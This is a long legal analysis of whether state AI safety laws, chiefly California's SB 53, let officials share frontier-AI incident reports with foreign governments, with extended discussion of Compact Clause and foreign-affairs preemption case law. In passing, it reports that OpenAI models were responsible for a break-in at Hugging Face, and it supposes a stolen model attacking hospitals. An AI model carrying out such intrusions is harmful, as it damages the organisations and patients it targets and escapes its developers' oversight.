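The broad reading fits the words slightly better. But nothing in the definitions or the sharing provision suggests that legislators had foreign governments in mind, and a judge worried about the consequences could reasonably read the text narrowly. The DFS office might be more comfortable with the broad reading, because the department already deals with foreign financial regulators. S. 8828 also has a section on rulemaking authority, so the department may be able to clarify the phrase by regulation before anyone needs to rely on it.

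A court might not get a chance to rule until after a state had sent a report abroad. The developer would have the strongest reason to object but might not know that the report had been sent. If New York emailed a report to the Canadian government and a court later found this unlawful, the court could not undo the disclosure.

### Weighing the risks of sending a report

Even a permitted recipient might not get a report. Before sending one, even to the federal government, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. In New York, the office "may consider, at its discretion" the same four risks, so it could apparently send a report without considering trade secrets.

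California officials only have to consider the four factors, so an official who concluded that a report contained trade secrets could still send it to the governor. The factors also do not always favor secrecy. A report explaining how thieves got into the laboratory might help other thieves, but failing to warn another hospital is also a risk to public safety.

National security is the hardest of the four for a state official to judge. An official in Sacramento or Albany is unlikely to know whether a US intelligence agency is already watching the thieves and would rather not alarm them. It would be sensible to ask the federal government, which would then learn of the incident even if it never received the report.

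### Internal-use summaries and employees' reports

California's internal-use summaries would probably interest a foreign government most, but they are also the hardest documents to share. The state's sharing provision lists incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries. If that list is exclusive, Cal OES has no express power to send a summary even to the federal government.

A separate rule requires Cal OES to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". The statute does not specify whose personnel. Representatives of the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security belong to the cybersecurity center by law, and one of them might qualify. Counting a Canadian government official as "personnel" would require a much broader reading.

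The need-to-know rule protects "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", not only the summaries. It therefore arguably applies to an incident report if the incident involved internal use. The sharing provision lets Cal OES transmit that report, but the office can comply with both rules by sending it only to officials who need it.

Illinois has nearly the same rule, which also binds its attorney general. New York's sharing provision, by contrast, expressly includes the summaries. The DFS office must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to people authorized to know the information, but it may send a summary to another governmental entity on the same terms as an incident report. If "governmental entities" includes foreign ones, New York could share a summary with Canada, whereas California may be unable to share one with anyone.

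California's list also includes reports from employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These could contain earlier warnings than the company's own reports, because an employee can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt. The attorney general may forward the employee's report to the federal government. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report such dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not protect an employee who goes to a foreign government instead.

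### Public records requests

A Canadian official, like anyone else, can ordinarily request documents from a California agency under the California Public Records Act. But SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from that act. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions for incident reports and summaries. Illinois also exempts the unredacted versions of developers' audit reports and the auditors' working papers.

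An exemption of this kind normally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not forbid the agency to release it. The exemptions alone would therefore not stop the DFS office from sending a report to Canada in confidence. They are, however, the reason a foreign government cannot get one without the office's cooperation.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the reporting portal, says that developers and the public can file confidentially. It does not mention that Cal OES may share their reports with others, including the entire federal government.

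Confidentiality is also harder to guarantee once a document leaves the country. New York's exemption would not bind the Canadian government, whose own access-to-information law would determine who could read its copy. A careful state office would want a promise of confidentiality before it sent anything. But asking for that promise would make a one-time message look more like an agreement, so the Compact Clause could begin to matter.

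### What developers must publish

Foreign officials can read some of the most useful information without anyone's permission, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks on their websites. Each framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its security for unreleased model weights, its use of outside evaluators, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

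New York's law covers the same topics as California's but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A New York regulator could therefore demand more detail from a developer whose framework is vague, which would benefit foreign readers.

A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty, and outsiders can try to hold the company to it. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A foreign regulator could also compare a company's commitments with its conduct, but only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

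Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include the release date, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by including the required items in a system card or model card, where many companies already publish this kind of information.

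A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to others for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model that a company uses only internally needs no such report, however capable it is. This is a considerable gap for a foreign government worried about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), one of the two OpenAI models involved was powerful and unreleased.

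Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with the law. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. A foreign reader can therefore often tell that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. Because the national security exception mentions only the United States, a company that wanted to withhold a detail because it endangered Canada would have to rely on another ground, probably public safety.

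From 2028, when Illinois begins requiring audits, large developers will also have to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. The report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor will have had access to the unredacted versions of what the company published. For a foreign government without its own AI inspectors, these documents may be the best available evidence of whether a company does what its framework describes.

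None of these documents is a warning about a particular incident. Governments learned about the Hugging Face break-in because the companies chose to announce it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Voluntary disclosure can be quick, as it was here, but the company decides how much to reveal. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited its outside investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident.

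### The annual summaries

Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report does not appear to be out yet. California's register of agency reports has an entry for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date and showed no filing as of August 2026. Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, did not include one then either.

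SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the report to the legislature and the governor but does not require it to publish the report. But Cal OES posts its reports to the legislature on its website, so foreign governments will probably be able to read this one.

Foreign governments may not learn much from the Cal OES report, which must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Johnson (2025) noted that the report might clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but that the public would not learn which models were responsible. For example, a Canadian official might learn that developers had reported three incidents, and perhaps that two involved stolen model weights, but would not know which company to ask about them.

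The small number of frontier developers makes anonymity difficult. If Cal OES reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the company, especially if journalists had already covered the event. The office would then have to choose between publishing a very vague report and publishing one that let readers work out which company was involved. Twenty incidents in a year would be easier to describe anonymously.

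The reports will also be slow to appear. Cal OES might review an incident in February 2027 and not describe it until January 2028. A foreign government could still use the report when writing its own AI law, but it would come too late to help a hospital that is under attack.

New York's first annual report is due on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. Both could be more informative than California's, which covers only incidents, because each office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The DFS office could use this power to describe in general terms what it has learned from the internal-use summaries, subject to the same restrictions on trade secrets and security. California's attorney general must produce a similar annual report about employees' reports, also beginning on January 1, 2027.

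California's first report might contain no incidents. Cal OES has already concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported, and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told the August 2026 hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed. A foreign official could not tell from such a report whether nothing serious had happened, something serious had happened that fell outside the definition, or a company had failed to report.

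## What the Constitution says about state agreements with foreign governments

If New York's DFS office decides that "governmental entities" includes Canada, or California's legislature adds Canada to its list, state law would allow the sharing. The next obstacle would be Article I, section 10 of the Constitution. It bans states from entering any treaty, "Alliance, or Confederation", and even Congress cannot make an exception. The Compact Clause allows states to make agreements with other states or foreign powers if Congress consents. The same sentence, which Annenberg Classroom reproduces, also requires Congress's consent for states to keep warships in peacetime, so its drafters were worried about serious threats to the union.

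Under the Articles of Confederation, a state could make a treaty if Congress approved, as the Heritage Foundation notes in its guide to the Constitution. The Constitution banned state treaties outright but did not define a treaty or explain how it differs from a compact. No authoritative test has emerged since, according to the Congressional Research Service, and about the only clear example the Supreme Court has given of a violation of the treaty ban is the Confederacy in the Civil War. An exchange of AI incident reports with the Canadian government is nothing like that, so the Compact Clause is the more likely problem.

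In most of the case law on the Compact Clause, courts explain why they do not read it literally. A literal reading would require Cal OES to get Congress's consent before agreeing with Quebec on a date for a joint fire drill.

### Holmes v. Jennison: a fugitive in Vermont

In 1839 the governor of Vermont, Silas Jennison, ordered a sheriff to hand George Holmes over to an agent of Canada. A grand jury in Quebec had indicted Holmes for murder. The United States had no extradition treaty with Britain in force. Vermont had forwarded a similar Canadian request to Washington in 1825, and Secretary of State Henry Clay replied that the president had no authority to grant it. Holmes challenged his detention, lost in Vermont's highest court and took his case to the US Supreme Court.

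Chief Justice Roger Taney thought Vermont had violated the Compact Clause. He gave the word "agreement" its widest possible meaning, which included an unwritten "verbal understanding" that both sides accept and act on. Vermont could not deliver Holmes unless Canada took him, so Taney inferred that the two had agreed. He believed that the framers considered any dealings between a state and a foreign nation dangerous, and he wrote of cutting off "all communications" between them.

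Three justices joined Taney and the other four voted to dismiss the case, so the tied court set no precedent. Justice John Catron had intended to side with Taney, which would have given Taney a majority, but changed his mind after noticing that nothing in the record showed that Canada had asked for Holmes. Catron reasoned that without a request there was no agreement, and that Vermont had acted alone in arresting Holmes.

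Holmes went free anyway. The case returned to Vermont with amended papers, and the state judges concluded that Catron would have voted with Taney if he had seen those papers. In *Ex parte Holmes*, Chief Justice Williams of the Supreme Court of Vermont wrote that when one government makes a request and the other complies, they have made an agreement. Judge Redfield agreed to release Holmes, but only out of deference to the U.S. Supreme Court justices, whose reasoning he considered "wholly fallacious".

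On Catron's and Williams's view, it could matter a great deal whether Cal OES wrote to Ottawa on its own initiative or in reply to an email. That seems an odd basis for a constitutional rule, and the Supreme Court's later cases apply a different test.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed the clause

In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), Virginia tried to escape a boundary that the two states had surveyed and accepted decades earlier, in the early 1800s, by arguing that Congress had never consented to it. Justice Stephen Field wrote that the Compact Clause covers only agreements that tend to increase the states' political power and may interfere with "the just supremacy of the United States". He thought it would be absurd, for example, if states facing a cholera outbreak had to wait for Congress before working together to keep it out. Field did not strictly need this test to decide the case, because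 the Court found that Congress had consented by implication. Congress had long treated the line as the border when it drew judicial districts and organized elections.

The test mattered more in *U.S. Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). A group of states had signed a formal compact on taxing companies that operate in several states, and had set up a commission that could audit those companies on the members' behalf. Congress had never approved it. U.S. Steel and other companies facing audits argued that the whole arrangement was void. The Court disagreed after asking three things:

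- Did the compact let the states exercise powers they would not otherwise have?
- Did they hand any sovereign power to the commission?
- Could each state leave whenever it wanted?

A written compact with a permanent staff did not need Congress's consent because the states could already audit companies individually, remained free to reject the commission's rules, and could withdraw at any time.

In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), competitors argued that similar banking laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut amounted to an unwritten compact. The laws let banking companies from elsewhere in New England, but not from New York, buy local banks. The Court doubted that this was a compact because several of the "classic indicia" were missing. The states had created no joint body, neither law depended on action by the other state, and either state could repeal its law alone. The Court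 added that even if there was a compact, it did not threaten federal supremacy.

All three cases involved agreements among American states. The Supreme Court has never expressly applied their tests to an agreement with a foreign government, although in *U.S. Steel* it remarked that Taney's opinion was "not inconsistent" with Field's rule. That is a generous reading of Taney, who wanted to prohibit informal understandings about a single prisoner. Lower courts have applied the tests to foreign agreements. North Dakota's highest court applied them to a drainage agreement with Manitoba in 1917, and a California appeals court to a program that returned unaccompanied children to Mexico in 1989. In 2001 the State Department's legal adviser suggested that the Supreme Court would probably apply them too.

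### United States v. California: the carbon market with Quebec

The closest modern precedent for an AI reporting agreement is a dispute over carbon allowances, described in the Eastern District of California's *United States of America v. State of California* (2020). California and Quebec each adopted a cap-and-trade program in 2011. California sets a limit on greenhouse gas emissions that falls each year, and companies must hold an allowance for every metric ton they emit. From January 2014, a company in either place could use allowances from the other, and the two governments held joint auctions that raised about $12 billion for California over six years.

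The governments signed an agreement in 2013 and replaced it in 2017 with a similar one that briefly included Ontario. They agreed to consult each other, to keep the information they exchanged confidential and to try to give 12 months' notice before leaving. Under its terms, the agreement could end only if every party consented in writing, and it did not require anyone to change a law.

In October 2019 the Trump administration sued California, claiming that the arrangement violated the treaty ban, the Compact Clause, the limits on state regulation of foreign commerce, and the federal government's power over foreign affairs. Judge William Shubb ruled on the first two claims in March 2020.

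Federal lawyers called California's agreement with Quebec an "emissions treaty", a phrase from a 2007 Supreme Court opinion that said Massachusetts could not negotiate one with China or India. Judge Shubb dismissed this as a stray comment in a case that had nothing to do with treaties. He relied instead on *Virginia v. Tennessee*, which describes treaties as political arrangements such as military alliances, shared government, transfers of sovereignty and general commercial privileges. California and Quebec had kept their own targets and rules, and letting companies trade allowances was far narrower than, for example, the 1778 commercial treaty with France.

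On the Compact Clause claim, Shubb found none of the signs of a compact listed in *Northeast Bancorp*. The agreement did not depend on reciprocal legislation, was not limited to one region, and allowed California to leave. The two governments shared a nonprofit company that ran the auctions, but it had no regulatory power.

This last finding is the most open to challenge, because the agreement requires unanimous consent to end it. Shubb answered that California could stop participating at any time by changing its own regulations, which it had already amended more than five times without consulting Quebec. Ontario had withdrawn in 2018 without giving notice. A judge who gave more weight to the text and less to the parties' conduct might have disagreed.

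Shubb then considered the *U.S. Steel* factors. The only one still in doubt was whether the agreement gave California a power it would otherwise lack. He found that it did not, because states have long regulated air pollution. The federal government's last argument relied on the Clean Air Act, in which Congress consented in advance to pollution agreements among states but did not mention foreign governments. Shubb held that this was irrelevant because an agreement outside the Compact Clause does not need consent.

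The federal government dropped its foreign commerce claim, which left only its foreign affairs claim, the argument that federal foreign policy preempted California's program. The Eastern District of California rejected that claim in July 2020, but California's win was narrower than its earlier one.

The federal government first argued that the program conflicted with national policy. Shubb found no clear and express policy. A 1987 climate statute contained little more than general goals, and the program was consistent with the 1992 United Nations climate convention. President Trump had announced that the country would leave the Paris climate agreement and seek a better deal, but Shubb held that an intention to negotiate is not a policy that can displace state law.

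The federal government also argued that California had intruded on a field reserved to it, even if the program conflicted with no particular federal policy. Shubb agreed that the program went beyond a state's traditional responsibilities, because it created an international market and the legislature had openly hoped to encourage other countries to act. But the federal government also had to show more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs, and it offered no concrete evidence of one. Shubb contrasted this with *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), in which Massachusetts had refused to buy from companies that did business in Burma. Allies had formally protested, and Japan and the European Union had brought complaints at the World Trade Organization. Nobody had complained about California's agreement with Quebec, and in 2014 the federal government had described California's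 program as complementary to its own policies.

The Trump administration appealed, but the Biden administration abandoned the case (Mindock, *Biden Admin. Drops Challenge To Calif.'s Cap-And-Trade Deal*, 2021). The parties agreed on April 21, 2021, to dismiss the appeal (Climate Litigation Database, *United States v. California*). The Ninth Circuit dismissed it the next day in a one-paragraph order that did not discuss the merits (*United States of America v. State of California*, 2021).

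Shubb's rulings therefore bind no other judge. They also show fairly clearly what the federal government could do differently. If the State Department objected in writing before California signed an AI agreement, and could point to a negotiation with Canada that the agreement had disrupted, it would have the kind of evidence that was missing in 2020. Shubb also noted that California's partner was a province, but an agreement on AI incidents would more likely be with the national government in Ottawa. California could strengthen its position by writing a sharing law with the stated purpose of protecting Californians and no mention of leading the world.

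### What scholars disagree about

Duncan Hollis, a law professor, thinks courts should not simply apply the tests for agreements between states to agreements with foreign governments. In *Unpacking the Compact Clause* (Opinio Juris, 2010), a summary of his law review article, he says he found 340 agreements between states and foreign powers, and that their number and importance are growing. Hollis argues that the Constitution in effect contains two Compact Clauses, one for other states and one for foreign powers, and that Congress can decide which foreign agreements need its approval. If he is right, California is free to deal with Quebec partly because Congress has not made a rule requiring its approval.

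Hollis also argued in *The Elusive Foreign Compact* (Opinio Juris, 2009) that the executive branch lacks the capacity to control these agreements even when it knows about them. He thought it would also be awkward for the president to determine the scope of a power that belongs to Congress.

At the other extreme, Roderick Hills argues in *Keeping the Compact Clause Irrelevant* (2021) that everyone has always ignored the clause and should continue to. He thinks courts should treat it like the Constitution's guarantee of a republican form of government, which they generally leave to Congress. In the Heritage Foundation's *Compact Clause*, Michael Greve criticizes the Supreme Court's narrow reading, but he too observes that the Court has never struck down a compact for lack of consent.

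The disagreement matters most for non-binding pledges, which states often call memoranda of understanding. Ryan Scoville, another law professor, sent more than 650 freedom-of-information requests to state agencies and received over 750 commitments with foreign governments, according to HeinOnline's description of his collection, *U.S. State Commitments with Foreign Governments*. Those who think most non-binding pledges are lawful argue that a state has not made an "agreement" if it can withdraw at any time, and that such a pledge takes nothing from the federal government. Taney would have replied that what matters under the Constitution is an agreement's substance, not its form. An official who has signed a memorandum will usually try to honor it, whether or not a court could make her.

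The large number of these documents supports the permissive view, but perhaps less than it seems to. States have generally not had to disclose them to Congress, and Congress can hardly have approved of agreements it did not know existed. Still, no recent court has shown interest in Taney's reading, and it is hard to see how a nonbinding pledge could threaten federal supremacy under the modern tests.

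### Three ways to share AI incident reports

Suppose Cal OES, unprompted, sends the Canadian government one email warning that people with a stolen AI model are attacking hospitals and explaining how to recognize them. Cal OES promises nothing and asks for nothing. This almost certainly falls outside the Compact Clause. *U.S. Steel* and *Northeast Bancorp* both presuppose an agreement, and even Taney required an understanding that both sides had accepted. Canada can receive an email without doing anything, whereas it had to take custody of Holmes. Taney also accepted that a state may act for its own safety, and if the attackers are still active in California, helping Canada find them is partly self-defense.

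The answer is slightly less certain if Canada asks first, because of what Williams wrote in Vermont, but it would probably be the same, since answering one email would not increase California's political power. Asking Canada to keep the message confidential would create a small agreement, but Shubb did not object to the Quebec agreement's confidentiality article, which would have remained in force after the rest of the agreement ended.

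Suppose Cal OES and a Canadian ministry sign a non-binding memorandum stating that they intend to send each other reports of serious AI incidents, and that either may stop at any time. Taney would have called this an agreement and struck it down. Under the modern tests it probably needs no consent from Congress, because it sets up no joint body, does not depend on either side passing a law, and lets California leave. Whether it gives California any new power depends on whether the state could lawfully have sent the reports one at a time. If it could, a memorandum about sending them regularly adds little.

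The prediction is reasonably safe but not certain, because the best authority for it, the carbon market ruling, came from one trial judge. Reports about stolen models also concern national security more directly than carbon allowances do, so a court might scrutinize them more closely. The state can improve its chances through drafting, for example by reserving the right to withhold any report and promising to do so if the federal government asks.

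**A binding duty to notify within 72 hours.** Here California and Canada each promise to pass on every report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours of receiving it, and neither can leave without a year's notice. This is the most likely of the three to need Congress's consent, because each side's duty depends on the other's and neither can leave quickly, which are two of the classic signs of a compact.

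A formal agreement can still be constitutional, as the compact in *U.S. Steel* was. To strike down the binding version, a court would have to find that it threatens federal supremacy, most plausibly because the state loses discretion. If the FBI were watching the thieves and asked California to keep quiet for two weeks, the state could agree under a memorandum, but under the binding version it would have to either break its promise to Canada or refuse the FBI. The binding duty would also be hard to reconcile with SB 53, which tells officials to "strongly consider" national security before they send a report, so the legislature would have to amend the law first.

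A court would more likely than not require Congress's consent, but the opposite result would not be surprising. California's lawyers could argue that the state was only promising what it could do anyway, and that it could always repeal the law, as Ontario did. Their case would be weaker if the agreement also set up a joint committee with power to decide which incidents counted.

None of the three looks like a treaty as *Virginia v. Tennessee* uses the term. The binding duty would come closer if the parties also promised to help defend each other's networks, because the agreement would then begin to resemble an alliance, which a state cannot enter even with Congress's consent.

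### How Congress can consent

Taney pointed out that Vermont could have made an extradition arrangement with Canada if Congress had approved. Congress normally consents by passing a statute or joint resolution, which goes to the president, so a president who opposed an AI agreement could veto the consent. Congress can also attach conditions to its consent. It has approved some compacts that let states and Canadian provinces help each other in emergencies.

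Congress can also consent before an agreement exists. The Clean Air Act gives partial advance consent to pollution agreements among states, which may negotiate and sign them but are not bound until Congress approves. A similar clause on AI would let California and Canada agree on their 72-hour rule, but the agreement would not be binding without Congress's approval. Under *Virginia v. Tennessee*, Congress can even consent by implication, but a state would be unwise to plan on that. Congress had treated the boundary between those two states as settled for most of a century, and no AI agreement will have that kind of history.

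Crocker (2023), in *A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality*, proposes making congressional consent much easier to obtain. Congress would first have to set up a system in which states submit their agreements and its silence could count as consent. Courts would then not have to decide what "any Agreement or Compact" means, and states would have a reason to report agreements they now leave unreported. The system would suit AI incident reports well. California could submit its agreement with Canada before any incident occurred, and the federal government would learn of the agreement from California rather than from Canada.

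Congressional consent removes the Compact Clause problem, and the Supreme Court has held that it also turns an interstate compact covered by the clause into federal law. The same seems likely to be true of an agreement with a foreign power, though this is untested. If it is true, the federal government would have trouble arguing that a sharing agreement Congress had approved intruded on its foreign policy. A short section in a federal AI bill would be enough to give consent. It could name the countries with which states may exchange incident reports, require a copy for the State Department and let the president suspend the exchange in an emergency.

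## When federal foreign policy overrides a state law

Even if the Compact Clause lets Cal OES email the Canadian government about the stolen model, or sign a memorandum about future incidents, a court could stop the exchange on the ground that it interferes with American foreign policy. This doctrine, called foreign affairs preemption, can apply even when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. In 2003 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a California law that made companies disclose information to a state office, so the doctrine could threaten SB 53's reporting duty as well as the sharing of reports.

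The federal government argued both conflict and field preemption against California's carbon market with Quebec. Conflict preemption requires a federal policy that the state obstructs, while field preemption reserves the whole subject to the federal government. If the State Department had promised Canada that all AI warnings would come from the federal government, a warning emailed to Canada by Cal OES would conflict with that promise. Without a federal policy on AI warnings, only field preemption could stop the email.

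Courts rarely strike down laws on either ground. TLB's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026), a post on an international litigation blog, calls the doctrine "controversial and mostly moribund". But the Supreme Court may soon revisit it in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies over climate change damage. The companies argue, among other things, that the suit intrudes on foreign affairs. The Court heard the case on October 5, 2026, and JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* predicts a decision by mid-2027. The justices could avoid the foreign affairs argument, since neither of the questions they agreed to decide explicitly mentions it.

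### Zschernig v. Miller: an inheritance in Oregon

Field preemption in foreign affairs comes from *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), in which a woman had died in Oregon, leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners living abroad inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and the heirs would receive the property "without confiscation". The Supreme Court struck the law down, even though the federal government had told it that applying the law to this case would not unduly interfere with U.S. foreign relations.

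The justices objected that Oregon's law made probate judges investigate how a foreign legal system worked in practice, and whether its diplomats were telling the truth, to decide who inherited a house. The judges often reached unflattering conclusions about communist countries. Justice John Harlan agreed that the heirs should win, but only because a 1923 treaty with Germany protected them. He thought that until the federal government acted, states could legislate within their traditional areas even if their laws incidentally affected foreign relations.

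Koh, Swartz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brief of Amici Curiae Former U.S. Government Officials in Support of Respondents* that the Supreme Court has never again used the *Zschernig* majority's theory to strike down a state law. They wrote in support of Boulder in *Suncor* and would confine *Zschernig* to laws that make state officials judge foreign governments. That is an advocate's reading, but it fits the facts of *Zschernig* well.

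### Garamendi: California's Holocaust insurance law

The leading case on the conflict version of foreign affairs preemption is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi* (2003). The Nazi government had seized the value of many life insurance policies belonging to Jews. After the war, insurers often refused to pay survivors and heirs, some of whom could not produce a death certificate. In 1999 California passed the Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act to force insurers to disclose the policies they had sold.

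According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the law required every insurer doing business in California to disclose all the policies it had sold to people in Europe that were in effect between 1920 and 1945, whether or not the policyholder was a victim of the Holocaust. Insurers also had to disclose policies sold by related companies, even if the companies had become related decades later. For each policy, they had to report its current status, where the policyholder had lived and who the beneficiaries were. The state would put all of this in a public registry, and an insurer that failed to comply would lose its license.

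Meanwhile, the Clinton administration was trying to settle the same claims by negotiation. In 1998, European insurers, Jewish organizations, Israel and the association of American state insurance commissioners had formed an international commission to find unpaid policies and settle claims voluntarily. In July 2000, President Bill Clinton and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder signed an agreement committing Germany to create a foundation with 10 billion marks, half from the government and half from companies. Under the agreement, the commission would handle insurance claims that fell within its procedures.

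In return, Germany wanted protection from American lawsuits. The United States promised to tell its courts that its foreign policy favored the foundation as the only place to bring these claims, and to use its "best efforts" to get state governments to respect that policy. It did not promise that any court would dismiss a case. A similar agreement with Austria also covered insurance, but one with France did not.

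Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy treasury secretary, had already written to California's governor and insurance commissioner in November 1999. He warned that the new law was damaging the commission and could derail the German deal. The commissioner responded that insurers would have to disclose their policies, leave California or lose their licenses. The insurers sued. Judge Shubb, who later upheld the carbon market with Quebec, ruled for them, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against them.

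The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for the insurers. Justice David Souter began with the president's power to make executive agreements, which presidents have long used to settle claims against foreign governments. A valid agreement can override state law just as a treaty can. Souter wrote that the case would have been straightforward if the German agreement had expressly displaced laws like California's. It had no such clause, so the insurers had to show that California was interfering with the policy behind the agreement.

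Souter thought the interference was clear. The president had chosen to encourage companies to pay and to open their files voluntarily, while California threatened to close their businesses. Souter described the state as using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". California's threat weakened the president's bargaining position, because the United States could hardly offer German companies "legal peace" while a state was applying pressure. California also demanded far more information than the commission did, and the German government said that publishing it all would violate German privacy law. These conflicts remained even though California and the federal government both wanted survivors to be paid.

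He added that any doubt would count against California because its interest was weak. He contrasted the law with ordinary "blue sky" laws, which make companies disclose information to protect investors in general. California's law singled out policies sold to Europeans in Europe at least 55 years earlier. The state wanted to help its roughly 5,600 documented survivors, but the federal government was trying to help about 100,000 across the country.

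The majority did not choose between the two versions of the doctrine, but Souter suggested in a footnote that they could be complementary. The field version might apply when a state simply takes a position on foreign policy, with no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility. When a state is addressing such a responsibility, its law would be preempted only if it conflicted with federal foreign policy, and the stronger the state's interest, the clearer the conflict would have to be.

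Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices Stevens, Scalia and Thomas. She agreed that an executive agreement can override state law, but observed that none of these agreements mentioned public disclosure laws. California's act required companies to disclose information, which a survivor could then take to the international commission, but did not require anyone to pay a claim. She also doubted that the commission was working. Evidence from another lawsuit indicated that by November 2001 it had resolved only 797 of 77,000 claims.

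Ginsburg objected most strongly to filling gaps in the agreements with letters and testimony from officials such as Eizenstat. She would have let foreign policy override state law only when the president had "spoken clearly to the issue at hand". Souter answered that nobody suggested these officials had misrepresented the president's policy, and that the agreements endorsed a voluntary process that included disclosure.

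The dissent seems right about the agreement's text. The eight months between Eizenstat's warning and the signing were plenty of time to add a sentence about state disclosure laws. The majority's better argument is about what Germany expected, since Eizenstat's letter said that German industry wanted protection from legislation like California's as well as from lawsuits. None of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court, so the decision's current strength is hard to judge.

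Breedon (2007), a law review article, argues that lower courts have applied *Garamendi* too broadly. Breedon reads the Court as assuming three things: a formal source of law such as an executive agreement, a connection to a foreign entity, and some sign that the executive meant to displace the state law. If any of these is missing, on this reading, a court need not reach the *Garamendi* test. Justice Souter's majority opinion never lists these requirements, but they are a sensible way to keep an official's letter from having the same effect as a statute.

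### What presidents cannot do alone

The clearest way to displace a state's foreign policy is for Congress to legislate. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business in Burma. The Court relied on a federal sanctions law, passed three months after the state's, that let the president tighten or lift sanctions as Burma's conduct changed. The Massachusetts penalties applied whatever the president decided, so he had less to offer Burma or threaten it with. The Court expressly declined to rule on the broader foreign affairs power. Oxford University Press' *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* remarks that Massachusetts may have achieved its main aim anyway, by drawing federal attention to Burma.

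Six years earlier, California had won *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). The state taxed multinational companies using a formula that started from their worldwide income. According to Koh and colleagues, almost every developed country protested, one passed retaliatory legislation, and the executive branch opposed the tax for years. The Court held that executive communications without the force of law could not invalidate a state tax that Congress had condoned. *Barclays* concerned foreign commerce, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, and it involved no executive agreement. Those differences probably explain why California lost *Garamendi* nine years later, although the foreign protests had been more serious in *Barclays*.

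*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) put a firmer limit on the president. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had not been told after his arrest that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and others like it. President George W. Bush sent a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an obligation under international law, but it sided with Texas. It held that the president alone could not turn that obligation into domestic law, and said the cases upholding executive agreements were a narrow group about settling civil claims.

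Presidents who want more power than this tend to cite *Curtiss-Wright*, although Congress had authorized the embargo in that case. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the executive branch cited that opinion to claim exclusive authority over diplomatic relations in general. The Court accepted that claim only for the recognition of foreign governments, and stressed that Congress makes the law in foreign as well as domestic affairs.

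Koh and colleagues conclude from these cases that foreign policy overrides state law only when the state law conflicts with a federal act that has the force of law, or when the state itself takes a position on foreign governments. *Garamendi* does not quite fit this division. The executive agreements in that case had the force of law, but the Court found the rule that California broke in the negotiations and in what officials said about them, not in the agreements themselves.

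### Two Ninth Circuit cases about wartime history

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has applied *Zschernig*, even if the Supreme Court has left it alone. *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012) concerned a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs more time to sue over old insurance policies. Eleven judges unanimously struck it down under the field version, so they did not need to find a conflict with any federal policy. They thought the law's real purpose was to help victims of a foreign atrocity, which is not a traditional subject of state insurance law. They also thought California had taken a political position on a sensitive diplomatic issue by using the word "genocide", which Turkey disputes.

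EarthRights International, an advocacy group, had urged the court not to use the field version. It argued that even if some federal officials disliked the word "genocide", no federal act had the power to override the state law.

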